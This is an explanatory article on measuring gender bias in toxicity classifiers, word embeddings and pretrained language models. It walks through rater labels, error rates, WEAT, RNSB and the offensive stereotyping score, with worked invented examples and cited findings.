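# Gender-toxicity correlations in word embeddings and pretrained language models: how they are measured and what has been found

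## How toxicity classifiers and word embeddings work

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text as toxic or not. Publishers and platforms use these models to hide comments, rank them or queue them for a moderator, and researchers use them to measure how hostile a forum is. Almost all of them learn from examples and pick up regularities in those examples. These can include unwanted links between toxicity and identity terms, which are words such as "woman", "man" or "gay" that name a group of people without insulting it. For example, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) reported in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* that a classifier trained on an existing set of tweets classified "You are a good woman" as "sexist", probably because of the word "woman".

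A false alarm of this kind affects people who want to write about women, including women writing about their own lives. The harm depends on what the website does with the score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, give the example of a model that assigns high scores to any comment containing "gay". A site that deletes high-scoring comments makes the subject harder to discuss. A site that has moderators review high-scoring comments first may publish them sooner and make other commenters wait longer. If the site reviews comments in groups and publishes each group at once, the bias may not harm any author. The paper therefore distinguishes "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", an effect on people.

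Classifiers can also make the opposite error and miss abuse, which harms the people it targets. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) cites a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 54% of people who had experienced online harassment said they participated less in the project where it happened. Both errors can affect the same people. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free scoring service launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They conclude that it over-flagged LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs while under-detecting hate against marginalised groups. The service still became the field's standard tool. It will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

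### Where the labels come from

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labeled. Wulczyn and colleagues took 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and paid crowd workers to answer the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Workers first had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten workers judged each comment.

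The ten answers must then be combined into one label. If seven of the ten raters call a comment an attack, the label can be either the majority's answer, "attack", or the fraction, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both, and the classifier trained on fractions performed better, even at predicting the majority vote. Their raters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants disagreed to some degree on 85% of the comments. A classifier's "false positive" may therefore be a comment that people also disagreed about.

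The question raters are asked also matters. Dixon and colleagues define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's instructions to raters were looser, because either rudeness or the likelihood of driving people away was enough.

"Hateful" is narrower than "toxic". *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled tweets in African languages, uses "hateful" only for hatred or encouragement of violence based on traits such as race, religion or gender. It labels swearing and name-calling "abusive", so "This paragraph is garbage, you moron" is toxic and abusive but not hateful.

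The label "sexist" overlaps with all of these. Park and colleagues' sexist tweets came from a collection that Waseem and Hovy began in 2016. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) reprints the collection's criteria, which include negatively stereotyping a minority and defending sexism. Neither criterion requires a rude word, so "Women are happier at home" could well count as sexist under them and still get a low toxicity score.

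Raters struggle to tell these categories apart. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, began with seven labels, including "offensive", "abusive", "aggressive" and "cyberbullying", and merged or dropped the ones that crowd workers kept confusing. The final labels were abusive, hateful, spam and normal.

### Words as vectors

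A classifier computes with numbers, so every word needs a numerical form. A static word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, learned from the company the word keeps in a large body of unlabelled text. The best-known methods for making one are word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Words that occur in similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions agree:

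cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings often use 300 numbers per word, but this invented example uses two. Let "woman" be (3, 4), "man" (4, 3) and "idiot" (0, 2). These vectors have lengths 5, 5 and 2. The cosine similarity between "woman" and "idiot" is (3 × 0 + 4 × 2) / (5 × 2) = 0.8, and between "man" and "idiot" it is (4 × 0 + 3 × 2) / (5 × 2) = 0.6, so "woman" is closer to the insult by 0.2. Doubling the length of any vector would not change these results, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

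Fortuna and colleagues applied the same idea to whole datasets. They averaged the fastText vectors of all the texts with a given label and compared the averages by cosine distance. The average for the "sexist" tweets from Waseem and Hovy was closer to that for Wikipedia comments labelled "toxic" than to that for tweets another team had labelled "misogynous". "Sexist" and "misogynous" sound like synonyms but marked rather different text, so a gender result from one kind of classifier may not hold for another.

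To classify a comment, a model of this type looks up the vector for each word and feeds the vectors to a neural network, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. Fortuna and colleagues describe Perspective's classifier as a convolutional network, which combines the vectors of neighbouring words, that takes GloVe vectors adjusted by further training as input. The embedding helps with words that are rare in the labelled comments. If "wife" lies near "woman", what the classifier learns about "woman" partly carries over to "wife". This helps the classifier recognise rare insults, but it can also spread a mistaken association with toxicity from one identity term to another.

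### Pretrained models, and where gender gets in

A static table gives "trash" the same vector in "take out the trash" and in "women are trash". A pretrained language model such as BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, instead computes a new vector for each word from the sentence around it. Developers first train the model to predict hidden words in a very large amount of text. They then fine-tune it by adding a small output layer for the toxicity score and continuing training on labelled comments, adjusting the network's weights until its scores match the labels. Some newer moderation models, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy defining harmful content in their prompt. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the policy therefore chooses the definition.

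A link between gender words and toxicity can enter this process at three points, the earliest of which is the pretraining text. If "woman" often appears near insults in the web pages or news used to train an embedding, its vector will reflect that before anyone labels comments.

The labelled data can also link identity words to toxicity. Dixon and colleagues found "gay" in 3% of their toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and collecting tweets by keyword can skew a dataset in the same way for gender words. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between bias from how researchers sample posts and bias from how raters judge them.

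During training, models often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). Suppose 80 of the 100 training tweets that contain "woman" are labeled "sexist". Giving the word more weight reduces the error on 80 tweets and increases it on 20, so training gives it more weight unless other words already explain the labels. Only more harmless sentences about women would push the weight back down.

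### Ten comments

The error rates in this field are all simple fractions. The table shows ten invented comments, each with the raters' verdict and a score from an imaginary classifier that flags any comment scoring above 0.5.

| Comment | Raters' label | Score | Outcome at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | toxic | 0.95 | flagged |
| Women are too stupid to vote | toxic | 0.90 | flagged |
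| You are a good woman | not toxic | 0.80 | flagged (false positive) |
| Shut up, you clown | toxic | 0.70 | flagged |
| My wife wrote this article | not toxic | 0.55 | flagged (false positive) |
| Back to the kitchen with you | toxic | 0.30 | passed (false negative) |
| You are a good man | not toxic | 0.20 | passed |
| I disagree with the second paragraph | not toxic | 0.10 | passed |
| The train was late again | not toxic | 0.05 | passed |
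| Thanks for the correction | not toxic | 0.02 | passed |

Suppose a classifier labels ten comments, of which six are not toxic and four are. It flags two of the six non-toxic comments, so its false positive rate is 2/6, or 33%. It misses one of the four toxic comments, so its false negative rate is 1/4, or 25%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 3/4, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 3/5, or 60%.

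Precision depends heavily on how common abuse is. Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in about 1% of a random sample of Wikipedia talk-page comments. If 100 of 10,000 comments are toxic, the imaginary classifier, with the same error rates, catches 75 of the toxic comments and flags 3,300 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision falls from 60% to about 2%.

All four figures also change with the threshold. At 0.85, both false positives in the table disappear, but the false negative rate doubles to 50%. The score itself doesn't determine what the threshold should be. Hartmann and colleagues stress that a Perspective score does not correspond to severity, to how common abuse is or to how many raters would agree. To compare models, Dixon and colleagues, and later Park and colleagues, used the "equal error rate" threshold, where the false positive and false negative rates match, but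 a real website might well choose a different one.

AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table holds 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the toxic comment scores higher in 21 of them, for an AUC of 0.875. In the other three, a harmless comment about a woman scores higher: "You are a good woman" outranks both the clown and the kitchen comments, and "My wife wrote this article" outranks the kitchen one.

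That pattern appears only when the false positive rate is calculated separately for each group, not in the AUC of 0.875. The rate is 2 out of 2 for harmless comments that mention a woman and 0 out of 4 for other harmless comments. The test set also has to contain enough harmless comments about women. Park and colleagues warn that a test set split off from skewed data has the same skew, so a classifier that relies on the word "woman" can look accurate on it.

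### Two kinds of bias score

The invented examples give two measures of gender bias. The gap of 0.2 between the cosine similarities is an intrinsic measure, calculated from the embedding or pretrained model before it is applied to a task. The gap between the false positive rates is an extrinsic measure, calculated from the errors of a finished classifier.

Intrinsic scores need no labelled comments or finished classifier, but they may not predict extrinsic scores, so a developer cannot rely on screening an embedding once and reusing it everywhere. Labelled data and training can each strengthen the embedding's link between gender and toxicity, cancel it or create one that the embedding never had. Debiasing, which means altering vectors, data or training to lower a measured bias score, does not necessarily improve both scores. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*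 (2019) reports that traditional ways of debiasing an embedding can make the classifier built on it more biased, because the altered vectors transmit gender information with less noise.

### Mention, target and author

"Gender" here can mean the gender a text mentions, the gender it attacks or the gender of its writer. "My wife thinks the referee is an idiot" mentions a woman and attacks a referee. "Back to the kitchen with you" mentions no gender, but its target is probably a woman. A man or a woman could have written either sentence.

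Most of the available data record which genders a comment mentions. Borkan and colleagues, for example, had raters mark the genders mentioned in 450,000 of the 1.8 million online comments in their dataset. A comment marked "female" may praise a woman, insult her or quote somebody else's insult.

The target of abuse is harder to determine. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) distinguishes abuse directed at a particular person from abuse of a group, and divides each into explicit abuse and implicit abuse, which a reader may need context to recognise. Wulczyn and colleagues gave their raters separate boxes for an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party and an attack that the comment quotes, but did not use the answers in their study.

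Dixon and colleagues designed their method around identity terms partly because demographic information about writers and readers is often missing. *The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) calls skewed results on texts that contain identity terms "explicit bias" and treats bias tied to the author as a separate, implicit kind. Perspective receives only the text, so the words of an insult get the same score whether a man writes them or a woman repeats them to report the insult. Without data on who wrote the comments, a high false positive rate on comments that mention women does not establish that a site removes more comments by women.

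## Gender words in the training data

The word "gay" was one of many that Dixon and colleagues counted in the 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages on which they trained their classifier. They drew up a list of 51 identity terms and published figures for 13, including these seven:

| Term | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
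| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

Multiplying the ratio by the overall share of toxic comments also gives the chance that a comment with the word is toxic. About 9.6% of the comments are toxic, so the chance for "gay" should be about 6 × 9.6%, or 58%. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted directly in the full collection of 159,686 comments and got 57.4%.

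The same calculation gives 9.6% for "feminist", which means no link, but it is based on very few comments. If 9.6% of the training comments are toxic, the 0.05% of toxic comments that contain the word amount to about six. The published figures don't include "woman", "man", "female" or "male".

Borkan and colleagues report toxicity rates for Civil Comments, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments. Raters judged 8.00% of all the comments toxic. The share was higher for comments that mention women (13.68%), men (15.03%), transgender people (21.29%) and gay people (28.38%). *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same figures for a slightly larger version of the data.

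That result is less reliable than its precise figures make it seem. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) uses the same 1.8 million comments and finds that only 9.14% of those mentioning women and 9.60% of those mentioning men are toxic. It counts more comments that mention women than Borkan and colleagues do, but fewer toxic ones, so the two teams must have selected comments differently. The share for men is still slightly higher, but most of the gap between either gender and the average disappears.

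Text can also mention a gender without attacking it, as *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) prints two comments from the collection that mention women. The raters' toxicity score is 0.83 for "Who would read a book by a woman." and 0 for a question about why someone assumed that the nurses in a story were women.

### From a count to a weight

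A hypothetical training set of 1,000 comments illustrates what a classifier can learn from such counts. The word "woman" appears in 100 of the comments, and 60 of those are toxic. Of the other 900, 90 are toxic.

The odds of toxicity are the number of toxic comments divided by the number of non-toxic ones. They are 60/40 = 1.5 for comments that contain "woman" and 90/810 = 0.111 for comments that don't, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.111 = 13.5.

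Now take the simplest possible classifier, a logistic model that looks only for this one word:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx))

Here x is 1 if the comment contains "woman" and 0 if it does not. Training finds the b and w that best fit the labels. With a single word, the best fit reproduces the two observed shares exactly, so b is the natural logarithm of 0.111, about −2.2, and w is the natural logarithm of 13.5, about 2.6. The model scores "The new chair is a doctor" at 0.1 and "The new chair is a woman" at 0.6, which is over the usual threshold of 0.5.

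Flagging every comment that contains "woman" improves overall accuracy. This model classifies 870 of the 1,000 comments correctly, compared with 850 for a classifier that flags nothing, but it also produces 40 false positives, which are harmless comments flagged for containing the word.

A real classifier also learns from other words, which can lower the score of a harmless sentence without changing the weight of "woman". Suppose one insult appears in five-sixths of the toxic comments, with or without "woman", and in no harmless ones. Among comments without the insult, 10 of the 50 that contain "woman" are toxic, as are 15 of the other 825. The odds ratio is still 13.5 and the weight is still 2.6. But the score of "The new chair is a woman" falls below the threshold, to 0.2, because the insult now accounts for most of the toxicity.

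An odds ratio of 13.5 is about right for "gay", since the counts from Zhang and colleagues give roughly 13. For a mention of women in Civil Comments, the figures from Borkan and colleagues give only about 1.9. That is a weight of 0.6, which would raise a score of 0.10 to 0.17. For men the ratio is about 2.1. The ratios for women and men are rough, because most of the comments used for comparison were never checked for mentions of gender. Still, nothing in the general comment data links "woman" to toxicity nearly as strongly as "gay".

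Larger networks can weight a word differently in different contexts, but Dixon and colleagues found that theirs still overgeneralised. They attributed this to a shortage of harmless examples in the training data.

### How collecting tweets creates a link

The link can be much stronger in data that researchers collect to study sexism. Abuse is rare in a random sample, at most about 3% of tweets by one estimate, so a team that wants thousands of examples usually searches for them.

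For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms, including "feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen", "gamergate" and "MKR", short for an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They collected 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

They wanted the searches to return both offensive tweets and harmless ones that use sensitive words. Even so, "women", "girls" and "female" are among the ten most common words in the sexist tweets. Their classifier was a logistic model like the one above, but built on fragments of words. The fragments that most strongly predicted sexism include "wom", "girl" and "fem", along with pieces of "sexist" and of a gendered slur.

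Some words in these tweets were even more strongly associated with abuse than gender words. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ranked the words by pointwise mutual information with abuse, which is the logarithm of the ratio in the table above. The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of the tweets argue over whether women should commentate on football, and the searches had brought in few other tweets about sport. In the collection by Founta and colleagues, which also comes from Twitter but is much closer to a random sample, the top ten are nearly all swear words, slurs and insults.

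Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's data and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers judged that at most 5% were.

They also measured how much the classifier's performance depended on such words, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The classifier scored 80.5 on Waseem and Hovy's own tweets, 74.7 with 25 topic words deleted, and 76.3 with the 17 search terms deleted instead. On five other datasets it scored only 53 to 62. Those datasets come from different websites and define abuse differently, so sampling can't explain all of that last drop.

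Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, so some of what the classifier learned as sexism may be those two users' habits.

Searching by keyword makes these problems more likely, but *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) notes that other ways of selecting data don't rule them out. For example, nobody collected the Wikipedia comments by searching for "gay", but the word is six times as common in the toxic ones.

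### What raters add

Raters' mistakes can strengthen a link already in the text. Suppose only 50 of the 100 invented comments with "woman" deserve the label "toxic", and raters wrongly give it to ten more. Those ten mistakes raise the odds ratio from 9 to 13.5.

Sexism labels seem especially likely to depend on the annotator. Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets in their dataset themselves, then asked a 25-year-old gender studies student to review the labels. Agreement was high overall, but 85% of the disagreements were about sexism, and 98% of the reviewer's changes were to "neither" (neither racist nor sexist). Waseem and Hovy tended to label tweets without context as sexist, while the reviewer did not. For example, one tweet told a cooking show contestant that she wasn't the only one who had fought hard. They thought it was sexist because it singled out a woman, but the reviewer thought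 it was about hard work.

Evidence about how raters' gender affects their toxicity ratings is limited. Garg and colleagues advise dataset builders to consider raters' political, religious and social views. They add that telling raters who wrote a comment can help them recognise harmless uses of a word or can trigger their prejudices. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) uses 25,500 comments from Civil Comments to test whether raters' identity affects their ratings, but it covers African American and LGBTQ people, not women as a group.

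*ModelCitizens* (2025) takes posts about eight groups, including women, from an existing collection, ToxiGen, and records whether each rater belonged to the group a post was about. Of the 1,029 posts about women, 38.5% are toxic, compared with 40.0% for the whole dataset and 48.1% for posts about Black people. These rates give a classifier trained on the posts little basis for singling out women among the eight groups. But *ModelCitizens* selected the posts group by group, so the rates don't measure how often people abuse women online.

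### Whether the link is spurious

Some of the link between gender words and toxicity comes from real abuse. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* that the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of posts labelled for offensiveness, has 24,975 entries targeting women and 3,615 targeting men. They call these entries tweets, but the entries for all groups add up to far more than the 44,671 tweets in the collection, so they may be counting individual ratings. If people attack women more than men, even a representative sample could link "woman" to toxicity. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a link spurious.

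Zhang and colleagues imagine an ideal world in which a comment's chance of being toxic does not depend on which group it mentions, and they treat every real dataset as a biased sample from that world. This is more a moral assumption than a finding, and they say so openly. The obvious objection is that a classifier has to work in the real world, where abuse is not spread evenly across groups.

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument and apply it to every word. They argue that understanding a sentence requires combining its words, so no single word should help predict the label. Even "amazing" can appear in a bad review, after "not" or in sarcasm. In their ideal dataset with two labels, both labels are equally likely given any single word, and they consider any deviation an artifact of how people produced the data.

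They model the departure as selective discarding. Start with a balanced pool, and let someone throw out harmless comments that contain "woman" with probability r, drawing a replacement each time. The toxic share of comments with the word becomes

1 / (2 − r)

so discarding a third of the harmless ones is enough to produce the 60% in the invented example. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. With 100 comments containing the word, 60% is two standard errors away from an even split, and with 10,000 it is twenty.

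On this account, "idiot" is as spurious a cue as "woman", which comment moderators would find hard to accept. Gardner and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that a word like "amazing" is useful for a system that only has to classify reviews accurately, and misleading only when testing whether a machine understands language.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that some of these correlations are much worse than others. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise in a set of restaurant reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review positive, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. "Pizza" correlates with praise only because these reviewers happen to like pizza, and the correlation could easily be reversed in another set. Eisenstein argues that correlation is necessary but not sufficient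 for this kind of spuriousness. Word counts alone therefore can't show which correlations are spurious, and someone has to know which changes should affect the label.

Changing "man" to "woman" in "You are a good man" leaves the sentence harmless, whereas replacing "idiot" with "expert" turns an insult into a compliment. Dixon and colleagues' template test applies the first kind of change to thousands of sentences.

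Sexism is a harder case because the label does depend on the noun. Changing "Women are happier at home" to "Cats are happier at home" removes the sexism. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that this is the more common situation in language tasks, with a change of word able to change the right answer even though the word alone does not determine it. A sexism detector that ignored "women" would miss much of the sexism it is meant to detect. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, likewise found, using English data from four platforms, that different kinds of spurious cue need different treatment.

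The problem, then, is that the classifier gives "woman" the same weight regardless of the rest of the sentence. In the invented data, 60% of comments containing "woman" are toxic, so a moderator who had to choose comments to check without seeing them could reasonably start with those. But a classifier can use the whole comment, and nothing in "The new chair is a woman" is hostile, while the 60% figure reflects how someone collected a thousand other comments.

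## How close gender words lie to swear words in static embeddings

The embedding may also link "woman" to toxicity by placing the word's vector near those of insults. Several teams have measured how close gender words are to unpleasant or obscene words, and their results depend a good deal on which words they compare and how they scale the result.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) still describes the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) as arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair ideas. WEAT uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times.

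The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. To look for toxicity, X could hold words for women, Y words for men, A insults and B compliments. Each target word w first gets a score of its own:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that the word is closer, on average, to the insults than to the compliments. The test statistic is the sum of these scores over X minus their sum over Y. The effect size puts the same comparison on a standard scale that runs from −2 to 2:

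d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A permutation test then estimates how likely the result is to arise by chance. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and counts how often the statistic is higher than for the real lists.

Suppose two words for women score 0.3 and 0.1, and two words for men score 0.2 and −0.2. The means are 0.2 and 0, the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.187, and d is 1.07. Four words can be split into two pairs in six ways, and one gives a higher statistic than the real split, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large, but this one could easily be due to chance. Caliskan and colleagues warn that their effect sizes and p-values don't have the same meaning as in psychology, because the test's subjects are words rather than people.

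They ran ten such tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81, larger than the 1.50 for associating flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The other two gender tests had effect sizes of 1.06 for mathematics versus the arts and 1.24 for science versus the arts. None of the ten compared words for women and words for men on unpleasantness. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) made a similar comparison using lists of positive and negative emotion words, and found no clear difference between male and female first names.

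A large effect size also doesn't show that an association is strong. Dividing every s by ten leaves d unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that if every list contains one word, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. With one-word lists, they could get almost any result by choosing the words. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", and as more female when they were "man" and "woman", both times with a p-value of zero.

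That p-value is weaker evidence than it appears, because two words can be divided in only two ways, so p can only be 0 or 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues used eight words in each list for their gender tests, which allows 12,870 divisions. The door and curtain example doesn't overturn those results, but it is a good reason to distrust WEAT scores from short lists.

### A small classifier as a yardstick

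Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, objected that distances between vectors don't show how an embedding would lead a system to discriminate. For their own measure, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), they take a published list of positive and negative words and fit a logistic model that predicts from a word's vector whether the word is negative. Then they run identity terms through the model. These terms are neutral, so if the embedding is fair, the model should give them all the same probability of being negative.

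To get a single score, they divide each probability by the sum of all of them, which turns the probabilities into shares, and measure how far the shares are from equal. With t identity terms and shares p₁ to pₜ, the score is

RNSB = Σ pᵢ × ln(t × pᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, and it is zero when all the shares are equal. If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.3 and "man" 0.2, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 would give the same score, as would 0.2 for "woman" and 0.3 for "man". Finding out which group fares worse, or by how much, requires the original probabilities.

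RNSB can compare any number of groups at once, while WEAT compares two. Sweeney and Najafian used RNSB for national origin and religion but not for gender. For national origin, GloVe scored 0.62, word2vec 0.19, and ConceptNet, which draws partly on curated data, 0.01.

Negative sentiment is a loose stand-in for toxicity. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) compared thousands of words from 17 sentiment lexicons with the gender directions of seven embeddings. It points out that the lexicons often label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative. People may write with sympathy about a group whose words lie near "sufferer", so closeness to negative words is a more ambiguous sign of toxicity than closeness to swear words.

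### The offensive stereotyping score

In *SOS*, Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (2022) measured closeness to swear words directly. They define systematic offensive stereotyping (SOS) as a systematic association in an embedding between profanity and marginalised groups. They calculate the SOS score in three steps.

The team first built a single vector to represent profanity by taking a public list of 403 obscene expressions, dropping those of more than one word, and averaging the vectors of the remaining 279. They then computed the cosine similarity between that average and each of about 50 identity terms. Seven of these terms refer to women ("woman", "female", "girl", "wife", "sister", "mother", "daughter") and seven to men ("man", "male", "boy", "son", "father", "husband", "brother"). The rest name ethnic groups and sexual orientations or gender identities.

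The third step rescales the similarities within each embedding:

SOS(w) = (cos(w, m) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here m is the average swear-word vector, and "lowest" and "highest" are the smallest and largest cosines among all the identity terms in that embedding, so the identity term farthest from profanity gets 0 and the nearest gets 1. A group's score is the mean of its words' scores.

Elsafoury and colleagues applied this to 15 embeddings, built between 2013 and 2022:

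| Embedding | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Twitter | 0.679 | 0.447 | 0.232 |
| 4chan and 8chan | 0.880 | 0.699 | 0.181 |
| GloVe, web pages (840 billion words) | 0.318 | 0.192 | 0.126 |
| GloVe, web pages (42 billion words) | 0.567 | 0.462 | 0.105 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 0.435 | 0.347 | 0.088 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.293 | 0.209 | 0.084 |
| Urban Dictionary | 0.509 | 0.436 | 0.073 |
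| fastText, web pages | 0.284 | 0.215 | 0.069 |
| fastText, web pages, with word fragments | 0.473 | 0.422 | 0.051 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news, debiased (P-DeSIP) | 0.266 | 0.220 | 0.046 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news, debiased (U-DeSIP) | 0.266 | 0.220 | 0.046 |
| fastText, Wikipedia and news | 0.528 | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| word2vec, Google News, debiased | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.001 |
| fastText, Wikipedia and news, with word fragments | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0 |
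| SSWE, Twitter, trained on sentiment | 0.619 | 0.651 | −0.032 |

Women score higher than men in 13 of the 15 embeddings, with one tie and one reversal. The pattern is fairly consistent, but the 15 results are not independent, because three embeddings are altered copies of others in the table and several of the rest share much of their training text. Without the three copies, women score higher in 10 of 12.

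This result is compatible with the one from *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, which compared first names with emotion words. "Woman" can lie nearer to obscenities than "man" does even if "Amy" lies no nearer to "sad" than "John" does.

### Comparing one embedding with another

Within one embedding, rescaling keeps every word in the same order, so the women's mean is above the men's after rescaling exactly when it was above it before. Between embeddings this guarantee disappears, as two invented embeddings show:

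| | Lowest identity term | "man" | "woman" | Highest identity term | SOS, "man" | SOS, "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding 1, cosines | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Embedding 2, cosines | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

"Woman" is more than twice as close to the swear words in Embedding 1 as in Embedding 2. It is also closer to them than "man" is by a larger margin, 0.10 in Embedding 1 against 0.06 in Embedding 2. Yet the SOS score for "woman" is higher in Embedding 2, and so is the difference between the SOS scores for "woman" and "man".

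Elsafoury and colleagues rescaled the scores to make embeddings easier to compare, and they conclude that the vectors from 4chan and 8chan, two forums notorious for abuse, are significantly more biased against women than the rest. That may well be true, but a score of 0.880 means only that words for women in those vectors are near the top of the range covered by the identity terms. Words for men in the same vectors score 0.699, higher than words for women in any other embedding, but without the raw cosines this is not good evidence that they are more offensive.

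The ends of the range can also depend on a single unusual word. The two terms for the "straight" group, "heterosexual" and "cisgender", average exactly 0.5 in word2vec, probably because one has the highest score of all the identity terms and the other has the lowest. Rare words have unstable vectors, and "cisgender" was rare in the news text used to train word2vec. If "cisgender" has the lowest score, it sets the zero point for every other score in that embedding.

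### Swear words that mean a woman

Some English swear words, such as "bitch" and "slut", denote women. Their vectors should lie near "woman" because they share part of its meaning, as "actress" does. Other swear words, such as "bastard", usually denote men, so any difference in how close female and male words lie to swear words will partly reflect how many of each kind are on the swear word list.

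A few gendered swear words could produce a gap as large as most of those in the table. As an invented but not extreme example, suppose 20 of the 279 swear words denote women and each has a cosine similarity 0.3 higher with "woman" than with "man", while the other 259 are equally close to both. If all the vectors have length 1, averaging reduces the difference to 20/279 × 0.3, or about 0.02. The average of many vectors that point in different directions is also shorter than any of them. If it is half as long, the difference in cosine doubles to 0.04. If the identity terms cover a range of 0.3 from lowest to highest, rescaling turns that into a gap of 0.14, which is larger than 13 of the 15 in the table.

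Elsafoury and colleagues repeated their measurements with a second list, of 427 swear words, and again found significantly higher scores for marginalised groups in 11 embeddings. This doesn't rule out that gendered insults raise the scores, since the second list probably contains many of the same ones. They do not report recalculating the scores without the words that denote women or men, which would test this directly.

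Closeness that comes from shared meaning is misleading as evidence that the writers of the training text were hostile to women, because training on dictionary definitions alone would produce some of it. The source of the closeness may not matter at all for predicting false alarms, since a classifier that learns from labelled comments that "bitch" signals toxicity will treat words with nearby vectors as somewhat toxic too.

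### The check against surveys of online hate

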